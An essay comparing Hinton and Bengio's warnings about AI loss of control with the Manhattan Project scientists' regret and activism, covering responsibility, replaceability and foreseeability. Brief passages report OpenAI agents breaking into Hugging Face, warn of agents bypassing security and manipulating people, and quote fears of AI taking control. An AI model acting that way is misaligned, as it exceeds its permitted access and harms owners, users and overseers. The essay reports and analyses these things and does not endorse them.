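# AI pioneers' warnings and the atomic scientists' postwar activism compared

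## Who are the two groups, and why are they compared?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped create deep learning, the practice of training many-layered neural networks by adjusting their connections to reduce error on examples. ChatGPT and its competitors are built with it. Since 2023, both have publicly warned of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

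Commentators often compare the AI pioneers with scientists from the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 with British and Canadian help. In autumn 1945 some of those scientists started an organised political campaign about the bomb, known as the atomic scientists' movement. The scientists who matter most for the comparison are Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Joseph Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch. Oppenheimer is by far the most famous, though he was not one of the movement's main organisers.

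### How the two technologies work

An atomic bomb releases the energy of fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron (a particle without electric charge) hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and a few more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, creating a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction's course depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away; if it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station; and if it is above 1, the reaction grows, with *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round for every one at the start. With *k* = 2, some eighty rounds are enough to split about a kilogram of uranium, and because each round lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, this takes less than a millionth of a second. A small lump will not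 explode because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) defines critical mass as the amount at which a neutron from one fission causes, on average, one more. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, and separating enough of it for a bomb took enormous plants that only a government was likely to pay for.

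A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight" that stands for the strength of the connection, adds them up and passes on a result. Whatever the network has learned sits in the weights. To train it, a programmer feeds in an example with a known answer, say a photograph with the label "dog", and measures the gap between the output and the label, the error *E*. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, starting from the output and going back layer by layer, how much a small change in each weight *w* would raise or lower *E*. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

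new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. After very many such corrections, the errors become small. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in the same way to predict the next word of a text. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, which is one reason its makers cannot look up why it did something. People disagree about how much such a system understands. Hinton told the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that predicting the next word really well forces a system to understand the text. Sceptics answer that the networks only process writing about a world they do not live in.

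### The atomic scientists

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had the idea first. He left Germany for London in 1933, after the Nazis took power, and that September he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Waiting at a traffic light, he realised that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction, though he knew of no element that did this. The story comes from Szilard's later recollection, which UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* reproduces, and historians argue about the exact timing. In 1934 he filed a patent, which he had the British authorities keep secret. It described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor, and physicists of the time could reasonably have thought it far-fetched.

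The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 identified uranium as the missing element. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Szilard was working at Columbia University in New York when physicists there and in Paris found that splitting uranium released the extra neutrons. He then persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939, that Germany might be working on a bomb. The Manhattan Project eventually followed. Szilard worked at its Chicago site, the Metallurgical Laboratory, and in July 1945 organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan.

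Oppenheimer, an American theoretical physicist, directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. He raised no public objection before they were used, and he helped with the technical planning for their use. In 1949, as chairman of the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, he opposed building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. But after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, Szilard thought the United States had to start work on a hydrogen bomb as well, Hargittai writes. The atomic scientists never all shared one opinion, and people who cite "what the atomic scientists thought" are usually citing only one of them.

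The other two are less well known. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team and left before the bomb was finished. Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's magazine, in 1945.

### The AI pioneers

Hinton, who is English by birth, was a professor at the University of Toronto for about three decades, in a field that most of his colleagues thought mildly interesting at best. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Other researchers had worked out versions of the method earlier, but the paper showed that a network trained this way could form its own useful internal representations. Results stayed modest for a long time because computers were slow and training examples scarce. In 2012 Hinton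 and two of his graduate students entered a network in an annual image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from the network's top five answers for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, against about 26 per cent for the next best entry. Google bought their three-person company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google from 2013 until 2023, when he left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

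Rothman notes that Hinton's cousin Joan Hinton worked as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. More important for the comparison, Rothman also reports that Hinton spent most of his career thinking neural networks might succeed a century later, after his death. Szilard, by contrast, saw a weapon in his idea almost from the first day. If people who make a technology are responsible for what they could foresee, the two men's initial responsibility differs.

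Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. In 2003 he and three colleagues described a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text, an ancestor of today's language models. In 2014 he co-wrote a paper on machine translation that introduced "attention", a way for a network to weigh how relevant the words in a passage are to one another. Current language models depend heavily on it. He, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

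### From first idea to first warning

The physicists took about twelve years to get from first idea to first public warning. The AI pioneers took thirty-seven.

| Atomic scientists | AI pioneers |
|---|---|
| **1933:** Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish the backpropagation paper |
| **1938–39:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission; Einstein and Szilard alert Roosevelt | **2012:** Hinton and two students win the image-recognition contest |
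| **1942:** Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | **2013:** Hinton joins Google |
| **July–August 1945:** The first test in New Mexico, then the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| **Autumn 1945:** Manhattan Project scientists begin to warn the public | **Spring 2023:** Hinton and Bengio begin to warn the public about loss of control |

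Those totals deserve little weight. Neural networks are older than Hinton's work on them, and counting from the 2012 result would give eleven years, about the same as for the physicists. Wartime secrecy also distorts the left-hand column. Szilard and several colleagues had put their objections to the government in June and July 1945, but the public could not read them.

The last two rows differ in a way that does not depend on the starting date chosen. By the time the physicists spoke in public, the United States had used their weapon on two cities. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Fission* puts the dead at about 200,000, most of them civilians, which is near the top of the range of published estimates. When Hinton and Bengio spoke, deep learning was a general technology in wide commercial use. Companies sold it for transcribing speech, translating and recognising images, and millions of people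 had begun talking to chatbots. Some of those uses gave people plenty to complain about, but nothing like Hiroshima had happened, and the disaster that the two men described was still a prediction.

### The comparison in use

People have made the comparison anyway. Days after the Nobel announcement, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) grouped Hinton with Oppenheimer and Einstein. The comparison became much more common in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The magazine Nautilus reported that AI scientists seemed to be having an "Oppenheimer moment". In South Korea, the newspaper editor Cho Hyun-suk wrote that the new predictions went beyond Oppenheimer's remorse. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*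 (Gibbons, 2026), which criticizes the nuclear analogy, judges that it has prevailed over every other analogy for AI.

Writers differ on who in AI corresponds to the physicists. In the Nautilus article, they are mostly current or recent employees of AI companies and government institutes, whose position is closer to that of the Los Alamos staff in 1944 than to Szilard's in 1933. Szilard is a closer match for Hinton and Bengio, who contributed early ideas decades before the products, but he is less familiar to readers. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview*, his biographer William Lanouette attributed his relative obscurity to the spread of his work and to his being too far ahead of his time.

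Hinton himself has recently compared AI to a different part of nuclear history, accidents at civilian power plants. In November, 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reported his comments to the *Guardian* that the actions of AI agents revealed over the summer were a warning sign like the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He thought a "Chernobyl" might follow within that year or the next, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that brought down the payment system for a week. The plants' operators had not meant any harm, so these accidents fit his worry about AI better than a bomb that an air force drops on purpose.

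The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison as a whole. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that the two cases differ in their political economy, because today's AI race runs on enormous private fortunes and borrowed money, and that talk of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" hides this. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, grants the role of profit but calls many of the supposed differences overstated. It argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have real influence and therefore responsibility.

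Scholars of the nuclear analogy have written surprisingly little about that lesson. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) of Uppsala University reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to advise on governing AI. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles and reports, then screened titles, abstracts and introductions and checked reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that engaged too thinly with a nuclear case or made no recommendation.

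Hatz sorted the 43 into four problem areas:

- the early development and governance of transformative technologies, including the failed plans of the 1940s for international control
- international security risks and strategy, such as arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the favourite model
- domestic safety regulation, where the precedents are rules and liability law for nuclear power

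Scientists' activism is not one of Hatz's four areas. The closest work is a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which Hatz places in the first area. It examines Szilard's attempts to head off nuclear catastrophe before any bomb existed, partly by persuading physicists to keep fission research secret. Grace concluded that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The search itself may partly explain the gap, since Hatz's example keywords are terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", and a historian writing about petitions or protest could easily have used none of them. Even so, a review of this size suggests that scholars have drawn on the nuclear age's treaties and agencies far more than on the conduct of its scientists.

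Hatz also defends the analogy against critics who say the two fields are too different, arguing that we can still learn from a policy that failed in one field or could not work in the other. The same argument can be made for comparing the people. But she notes a limit, taken from an earlier study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, that the atomic bomb is a single case, so we cannot tell from it alone which of its features produced the outcome.

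The comparison has to be valid for the two groups of scientists' responsibility, influence and setting. Responsibility covers what they regret, whether having made a technology gives them duties that other citizens lack, and whether a worried scientist should leave the work or stay. Influence means what their warnings changed. Setting means the conditions they worked under, and Hatz finds that researchers repeatedly contrast state control of the bomb's early development with private companies' dominance of AI development.

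## What do they say they regret?

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, a journalist asked whether he regretted his work on AI. He described two kinds of regret. One is guilt over doing something you knew you should not do. The other is regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances, though it may not turn out well. He said he had the second kind, and that he worried systems more intelligent than us might eventually take control.

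Hinton's distinction depends on what a person knew at the time. It has no place for someone who did not know but could have found out, and that is how Bengio now describes himself. So it takes three headings to sort what the two groups have said:

- guilt: I did what I knew was wrong
- regret about the outcome: I would do it again on what I knew, but it may end badly
- regret about inattention: I should have looked sooner

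Very little of what Oppenheimer, Szilard, Rotblat, Hinton or Bengio said fits the popular picture of an inventor who builds something terrible and then wishes he hadn't. That picture doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of regret and puts most of the emphasis on guilt.

### Guilt

Oppenheimer is the usual model for the regretful scientist, and much of that picture comes from one sentence. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". Just before this, he spoke of the physicists' intimate responsibility for suggesting and largely achieving atomic weapons, and said that the use of those weapons had mercilessly shown the evil of modern war.

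When J. Robert Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin," he was speaking of physicists as a group, and he did not name any decision that he or they should have made differently. In a later interview he said that the sin he meant was pride, the physicists' belief that they knew what was good for mankind, rather than the deaths.

Oppenheimer came closer to expressing guilt in private. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman retold the story for years, with growing contempt and changing details, so the exact words are uncertain, but the gist is probably right.

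When Oppenheimer visited Japan in 1960, he told reporters in Tokyo that he did not regret having had something to do with the technical success of the bomb. It wasn't that he didn't feel bad, he added, but he felt no worse that night than he had the night before. The phrase "technical success" covers making the bomb work but leaves open whether the United States should have dropped it on two cities. Taken together, his statements seem to suggest that he felt terrible about Hiroshima and still thought building the bomb had been right. Quoting only the 1947 lecture or only the Tokyo remarks would exaggerate either his remorse or his lack of it.

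Szilard had better grounds for a clear conscience because he had petitioned against the bombing, but in his 1949 short story "My Trial as a War Criminal" he is convicted for his part in the atomic bomb. In the story, the Soviet Union has defeated the United States in a surprise attack with germ weapons, and the victors let Szilard choose between doing science in the Soviet Union and facing a trial like those of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. He chooses the trial and points to his record of opposing the bombing of cities. The court dismisses that record because he also drafted documents that are still classified, in which, for all the judges know, he argued the opposite.

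Szilard then watches the trials of Truman and his secretaries of war and state. Truman's lawyer argues that dropping the atomic bombs was no more a war crime than the germ attack that won the Soviet Union the war. The tribunal convicts Truman of breaking the "laws and customs of war" anyway, because it had not been customary before 1945 to drop atomic bombs on cities.

The story is satire, aimed mainly at the judges, who have just won a war with a weapon as indiscriminate as the one they are condemning and whose legal reasoning is absurd. Their verdict shouldn't be read as Szilard's verdict on himself. Still, he could have put only the politicians on trial. By including himself, he at least took seriously the idea that protesting the bomb later might not make up for having helped to create it.

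Szilard's statements outside his fiction sound more like foreboding than guilt. In his recollections he wrote that on the night in 1939 when he first saw that uranium gave off extra neutrons, he had little doubt that the world was headed for grief. After the first chain reaction in December 1942, he shook Fermi's hand and told him it would go down as a black day in the history of mankind. He kept working between those two days and afterward. He thought a German bomb would be worse, so he could expect the work to bring grief without thinking it wrong.

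### Regret about the outcome

Hinton's statements have changed much less since 2023 than the headlines about them. In the *New York Times* interview of May 2023, he said that a part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) omitted the "part" and reported that he regretted the work he had devoted his life to. The two sentences Fortune quoted from him don't contain the word "regret". In them, he said it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work.

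Within about a year of that interview, Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* asked Hinton directly about regrets. "I don't really have regrets," he answered. He repeated the excuse, then gave a better argument. Until very recently, he said, the benefits of AI had looked great and certain, while the risks had looked distant and uncertain. He said the decision to work on it might have turned out to be unfortunate, but it was "a wise decision at the time".

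We usually judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, separately from how it turned out. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug has not made a bad decision just because one patient has a rare and fatal reaction. The doctor may feel awful about it for years and would still prescribe the drug to the next patient with the same symptoms and no known allergy. Hinton claims to be in roughly the same position, except that he does not yet know whether the outcome will be disastrous.

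In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that he was very sad to have put his life into developing something that was now extremely dangerous, when people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*, he also said in the interview that he would not undo his work. He thought AI would have arrived without him, and that with the same knowledge he would have made the same decisions. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* (2026) summarised his sadness as regret that he had created AI, which leaves out both this statement and the half of his complaint that is about other people.

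Hinton came closest to the popular picture in his *Guardian* interview of 3 November 2026. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quoted him as saying "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", but its headline omitted "it might be". He also said that he does not see himself as an AI doomer, that AI could lead to great things, and that his gut feeling was that people were still in control.

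This probably doesn't contradict what he said in January. In the *Guardian* remark, "we" means humanity, and he is talking about whether the technology should exist. In January he was talking about his own choices. If AI would have come without him, staying out of the field would not have prevented it, so he can wish AI didn't exist and still stand by his career. This position depends entirely on the assumption that AI would have come anyway. Someone who thinks Hinton sped up its development by ten years will find the position much less comfortable.

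Hinton's other premise, that the risks looked far away, has some support. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports him saying in 2025 that ten years earlier he had not believed AI would get this far. (The same article presents his line about bad actors as a recent warning, though he had said it to the *New York Times* in 2023, so the dates of his views in news reports need checking.) But this premise only defends him against the charge of ignoring loss of control. In 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, according to a *New Yorker* writer who reported the conversation. He was working at Google at the time and stayed for another eight years.

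So Hinton did foresee serious harm from misuse by governments, and he carried on. That doesn't mean he thought the work was wrong, since he may have judged that the benefits outweighed the harm, as he told Lazarus. But his account of his regret is a little too simple, because it fits his fear of machines taking over much better than his fear of people misusing them.

### Regret about inattention

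Bengio is harder on himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, Bengio (2026) says that for years he played down colleagues' arguments that they were all building something unsafe. He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, meaning "believing what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing work he loved.

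In motivated reasoning, a person who wants a conclusion to be true accepts weak arguments for it and finds fault with strong arguments against it, usually without noticing the double standard. This differs from lying because the person sincerely holds the belief. Bengio says he told himself that any catastrophic risks from AI were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. Each belief made the other easier to hold, because a distant problem leaves plenty of time for fixes, and if somebody else is going to fix it, there is no need to check how distant it is.

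The release of ChatGPT ended this. Bengio writes that the "cognitive dissonance", the strain of holding beliefs that clash, became too much, and that he thought of his children and grandchildren. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier. In a November 2026 interview for CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), he said, "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier." He said he had looked at the good side of his work and too little at the consequences.

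Bengio also gives a kinder explanation in the letter, saying ChatGPT showed him that the field was much further along than he and many others had assumed. Plenty of people with no career to protect made the same forecasting error. If that were the only explanation, his regret would be much like Hinton's. People who have changed their minds also tend to be harsh about their old opinions, because calling the old view a bias makes the new one look unbiased, and Bengio may be doing some of this. But he says specifically that he heard the arguments and minimised them, and he has little to gain by inventing that.

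Bengio says that AI researchers predicted most of today's harms years or even decades ago. If he is right, the warnings were available to Hinton too, which weakens Hinton's "on what I knew" defence, because what a person knows depends partly on what he chooses to read. Bengio describes having needed the risks to look remote. Hinton does not describe his own past this way in any of the interviews above, and says only that the risks looked remote.

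Of the atomic scientists, Rotblat sounds most like Bengio. In August 1985 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his essay on why he joined the bomb project and later left it. Rotblat recalled that the idea of a fission bomb occurred to him early in 1939 and that his first reflex was to put it out of his mind. He compared himself to a person who ignores the first symptom of a fatal disease and hopes it will go away.

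Rotblat feared that somebody else would build the bomb, and over the following months he worked out a rationale for doing the research himself. If Germany got a bomb, he reasoned, the only way to stop Hitler from using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never planned for the bomb to be used, even against the Germans. He later called this reasoning folly, because a threat of retaliation would not have worked on a psychopath like Hitler.

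Both men describe talking themselves into something. Rotblat had more excuse, because Germany invaded his native Poland that September and the enemy in his argument was real. His argument would also fail if the Germans turned out to have no bomb, and he acted on that when the time came. Bengio believed that someone would find the fixes, but he had no date by which they had to exist, so he could go on believing it for as long as he liked.

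Rotblat's essay does not fit neatly under any of the three headings, though. He has the cleanest record of the five, but he said the least flattering thing about himself when he admitted, near the end, that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. Hinton says he would do the same again because the decision was sound, whereas Rotblat thought his own reasoning was bad and suspected he might do the same again anyway, because people tend to abandon moral principles once a war starts.

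### Deaths and forecasts

The two groups' statements have a good deal in common. Hardly any of them is a confession of guilt, and several of the best known are in the plural. Oppenheimer spoke of the sin of "the physicists", and Hinton of how "we" might have been better off. Bengio and Rotblat, who are less famous, are the ones who examined their own reasoning and found fault with it.

The largest difference is in what they had to regret. Oppenheimer was speaking after Hiroshima, and his later remark about pride does not change that, because nobody would have been asking him about sin if the bombs had never been dropped on Japan. Hinton and Bengio speak mostly of harms they expect. TechRadar's list from Hinton's *Guardian* interview includes mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and "society being torn apart". Hinton also described "alien beings" to Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather'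 of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. In January he said that if we create AI systems that don't care about us, they will probably wipe us out.

Bengio's list is similar. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP, in an interview The Straits Times ran as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, that AI agents might get through any company's security and might learn to persuade people to act against their own interests. Much later, he said, AI might no longer need humans to act in the physical world, and he named the destruction of humanity as one extreme. He also said that "people like me" had been expecting this for a long time. Unless he meant since 2023, that seems hard to reconcile with the letter he published three weeks later about how long he had refused to expect it.

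Some harm has already occurred. Bengio writes of new harms every week, and AFP reported his comments alongside OpenAI's disclosure that a swarm of its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July.

Regret over a forecast differs from regret over an event. Oppenheimer's listeners could dispute whether the bombing was justified, but not that it had happened. Hinton's regret about the outcome depends on an outcome that nobody has seen, so a listener who thinks the forecast is wrong can reasonably tell him that he has nothing to regret. His regret could also lapse if AI does great things and the disasters never come, because the decision he calls wise at the time would then look wise in hindsight too. Bengio would still have some reason for regret in that case, because he looked away from a risk that he ought to have examined.

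The physicists did have a period like this. In December 1942 Szilard, much like Hinton now, was sure that something dreadful had begun but could not point to anyone it had hurt. Wartime secrecy meant he could say so only to colleagues, while Hinton can say it on camera. According to TheWrap's review of the 2026 documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, Hinton calls warning people his main mission and muses that the wisest decision in 1946 might have been not to develop hydrogen bombs. By then it was too late to prevent the atomic bomb, but it was still possible to decide against the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had built yet.

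## Does helping to create a technology bring a duty to warn?

Hinton says that warning people is now his main mission, and most of us would think this decent of him. Creator responsibility is the stronger claim that people who helped make a technology have duties about its effects that other citizens lack. On this view, Hinton doesn't have the freedom a schoolteacher has to read about AI in the newspaper and then leave the subject alone.

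People who help create a dangerous technology might have a special duty to warn about it for four reasons: they helped cause the danger, they could have foreseen it, they understand it better than most people, and their work made them famous enough to get a hearing. One of these reasons can apply without the others. Otto Hahn helped cause the atomic bomb by discovering fission, but had no part in building it. Albert Einstein had done no research on chain reactions, but he was so famous that his name on a letter could get a president's attention.

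### Causal contribution

In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Einstein, who was on holiday on Long Island. They feared that Germany would get hold of the uranium in the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the Belgian royal family. Einstein dictated a first draft of a letter in German. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt and offered to take him a letter in person, so Szilard rewrote the draft for the president. In the final letter, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, perhaps too heavy for an aeroplane but small enough to carry into a port by ship.

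Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, after Germany had conquered Poland. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for the experiments at Columbia and then moved slowly for most of the next two years.

The more important push came from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 rather than tons. A British committee code-named MAUD examined the idea and concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took these findings to Roosevelt that October and got his approval for a serious effort.

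Historians generally think the MAUD report did more than the letter to get the bomb built. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the committee's work the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb. National pride may have influenced her view a little, but American accounts also treat 1941 as the turning point. The letter got the US government interested early. Nobody can say how many months that saved, and it may have saved none, because the government left the work with a slow committee.

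So the letter is weak evidence that Szilard caused the bomb. His laboratory work is better evidence, because he and Fermi designed the first reactor, the forerunner of the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

Oppenheimer's part is easier to state because he ran the laboratory that made the weapon and knew what it was for. He also distinguished between discovering and building. In *Atomic Weapons*, the text of a November 1945 talk, Oppenheimer (1946) said that the work at Los Alamos had involved little fundamental discovery. Two weeks before that talk, he had told his former staff that scientists had provided the foundation for atomic weapons and then made them.

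By that test, Hinton looks more like Hahn than like Oppenheimer. In 1986 he and his co-authors published a general way to train neural networks in a journal that anyone could read, and they weren't trying to build a weapon. A harmful AI agent in 2026 also depends on thousands of other people's decisions to build bigger networks, train them on much of the internet, let them act on their own and sell them, whereas only a few people decided that the bomb built at Los Alamos would be used on Hiroshima.

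Hinton's case doesn't match Hahn's perfectly, though. George Harrison, the dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Physics Today in the 1950s that we cannot pick and choose among the truths science uncovers. That defence fits fission, which is a fact about uranium, better than it fits backpropagation, which is a method that people designed. Hinton also built a working network in 2012 and then spent ten years at a company that wanted more such systems, which moved him from a position close to Hahn's some way towards Oppenheimer's.

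The British were holding Hahn and other German scientists in an English country house when the news of Hiroshima came. The officer in charge reported that Hahn was shattered and felt personally responsible for the deaths. Few people would blame him. In December 1938 he was trying to work out some puzzling chemistry, and he had no say in what the Americans did in 1945. People are not to blame for an event just because it would not have happened when it did without them.

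### "Somebody else would have done it"

Hinton answers the causal charge with the replaceability argument, that his contribution made little difference because someone else would soon have made it. In 2023 he consoled himself with this "normal excuse", a phrase that suggests he may not have found the argument fully convincing. By January 2026 he had dropped the irony, and The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* quoted him as saying, "It would have been developed without me."

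To test the argument, suppose that a researcher called Lind works on a technology that becomes dangerous in 2040. Without her, it would have become dangerous in 2042. Other people have been working on a way to control it since 2030, and each year of work adds 5 percentage points to the chance that they have succeeded. If the technology becomes dangerous before they succeed, there is a disaster.

| | Dangerous from | Chance that control is ready | Chance of disaster |
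|---|---|---|---|
| Lind works in the field | 2040 | 10 years × 5 = 50% | 50% |
| Lind never enters the field | 2042 | 12 years × 5 = 60% | 40% |
| Lind works in the field, and from 2030 her warnings raise yearly progress to 6 points | 2040 | 10 years × 6 = 60% | 40% |

The replaceability argument shows that it is unfair to blame Lind for the whole 50 per cent, because 40 of those points would have been there without her. But she did add the other 10, which is a lot if the disaster is large. In general, the risk she adds is the length of the delay multiplied by the yearly progress on control.

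That formula can also count in her favor, and a full account of what she did has to include the points on both sides. If nobody would have used the extra two years to work on control, her absence would have achieved nothing. And if the technology cures diseases, she brought the cures forward by two years as well.

The last row of the table matters most for a duty to warn. Lind can't take back her research, but she can still affect how fast other people work on control, and in the example her warnings exactly cancel the risk she added. In real life the two won't match so exactly. But "somebody else would have done it" is a claim about the past and has no bearing on what she should do in 2030.

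It is unclear whether Hinton is as replaceable as he says. He was not the first to work out backpropagation, and a Swiss group was winning image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011. But Hinton told WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most people in AI and computer science had thought his approach was nonsense. If so, few people were ready to take his place, and his absence might have delayed the field by more than two years, though nobody has a good estimate.

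A small difference in timing can also matter a great deal. In a lecture in the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*, the speaker recalls that Edward Teller, by then Oppenheimer's enemy, called Oppenheimer the finest laboratory director he had ever known. Another director of Los Alamos would probably have produced a bomb eventually. But the first test took place only a month before Japan surrendered. If another director had taken six months longer, the United States might never have used the bomb in that war, though historians disagree about how long Japan would have fought on.

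A further problem is that everyone in the field can use the same excuse. If ten researchers are each replaceable by the other nine, each can truthfully say that he made no difference, even though together they made the technology. Being replaceable doesn't release a person from responsibility for what he did, just as a burglar has to return a stolen television even if another burglar would have taken it.

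In *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, Nielsen notes that Rotblat left the bomb project even though he didn't think his leaving would affect its success. Rotblat accepted the premise of the replaceability argument but seems not to have thought it permitted him to stay.

### "Technically sweet"

For years, when people asked Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying that when you see something that is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* reports this answer, and the blog post *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* quotes the *New York Times* as saying that he no longer gives it.

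Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when nobody had a design that looked likely to work. He stopped objecting after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. At a 1954 government hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, he explained that when you see something technically sweet, you do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

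This is closer to a confession than to the boast or principle readers often take it for, because it describes how scientists behave without giving any reason why they should. His own conduct fits the description uncomfortably well. He and most of the other advisers had objected on moral as well as technical grounds, and a better design did not answer the moral objection.

Hinton once said nearly the same thing about himself. In the 2015 conversation with Bostrom, someone asked why he was doing the research if he expected governments to misuse it. He replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. This answer is more candid than the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it. It also helps explain why that excuse is so often true, since other researchers would have found the prospect sweet too.

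Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies deep learning, objects in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* that not every scientist goes ahead. Cooper cites Lise Meitner, who with Frisch gave the first physical explanation of fission. Meitner refused to join the Manhattan Project and said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Cooper's other example is Rotblat, who compared the work to an addiction in which the scientist makes the gadget first and finds a justification for it afterwards.

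In *The fix we are in*, a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, Oppenheimer (1945) told his audience that they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity" and that "if you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing". He added that scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. Whether the bomb was inevitable is a separate question from whether it was good. Nielsen finds many such statements by the bomb's makers strained, and suspects the makers of looking for self-justification. Meitner was also a scientist, and she could keep out of the work even though she couldn't stop the bomb.

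### Foreseeability

If Hahn escapes blame because he could not have known, then it matters what the others could have known. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, the philosopher Heather Douglas borrows a distinction from Joel Feinberg, also a philosopher, between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows that he is creating an unreasonable risk for others and carries on, while a negligent person doesn't know but ought to. A driver who drives at ninety through a village for fun is reckless, and one who does it because he hasn't looked at the speedometer is negligent. Douglas expects scientists to show reasonable foresight, but not to predict everything that will follow from their work.

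Szilard and Oppenheimer could not plead ignorance, because both knew they were working towards a weapon that could destroy a city. A critic would therefore have to accuse them of recklessness, and they would answer that the risk was reasonable because Germany might build one first.

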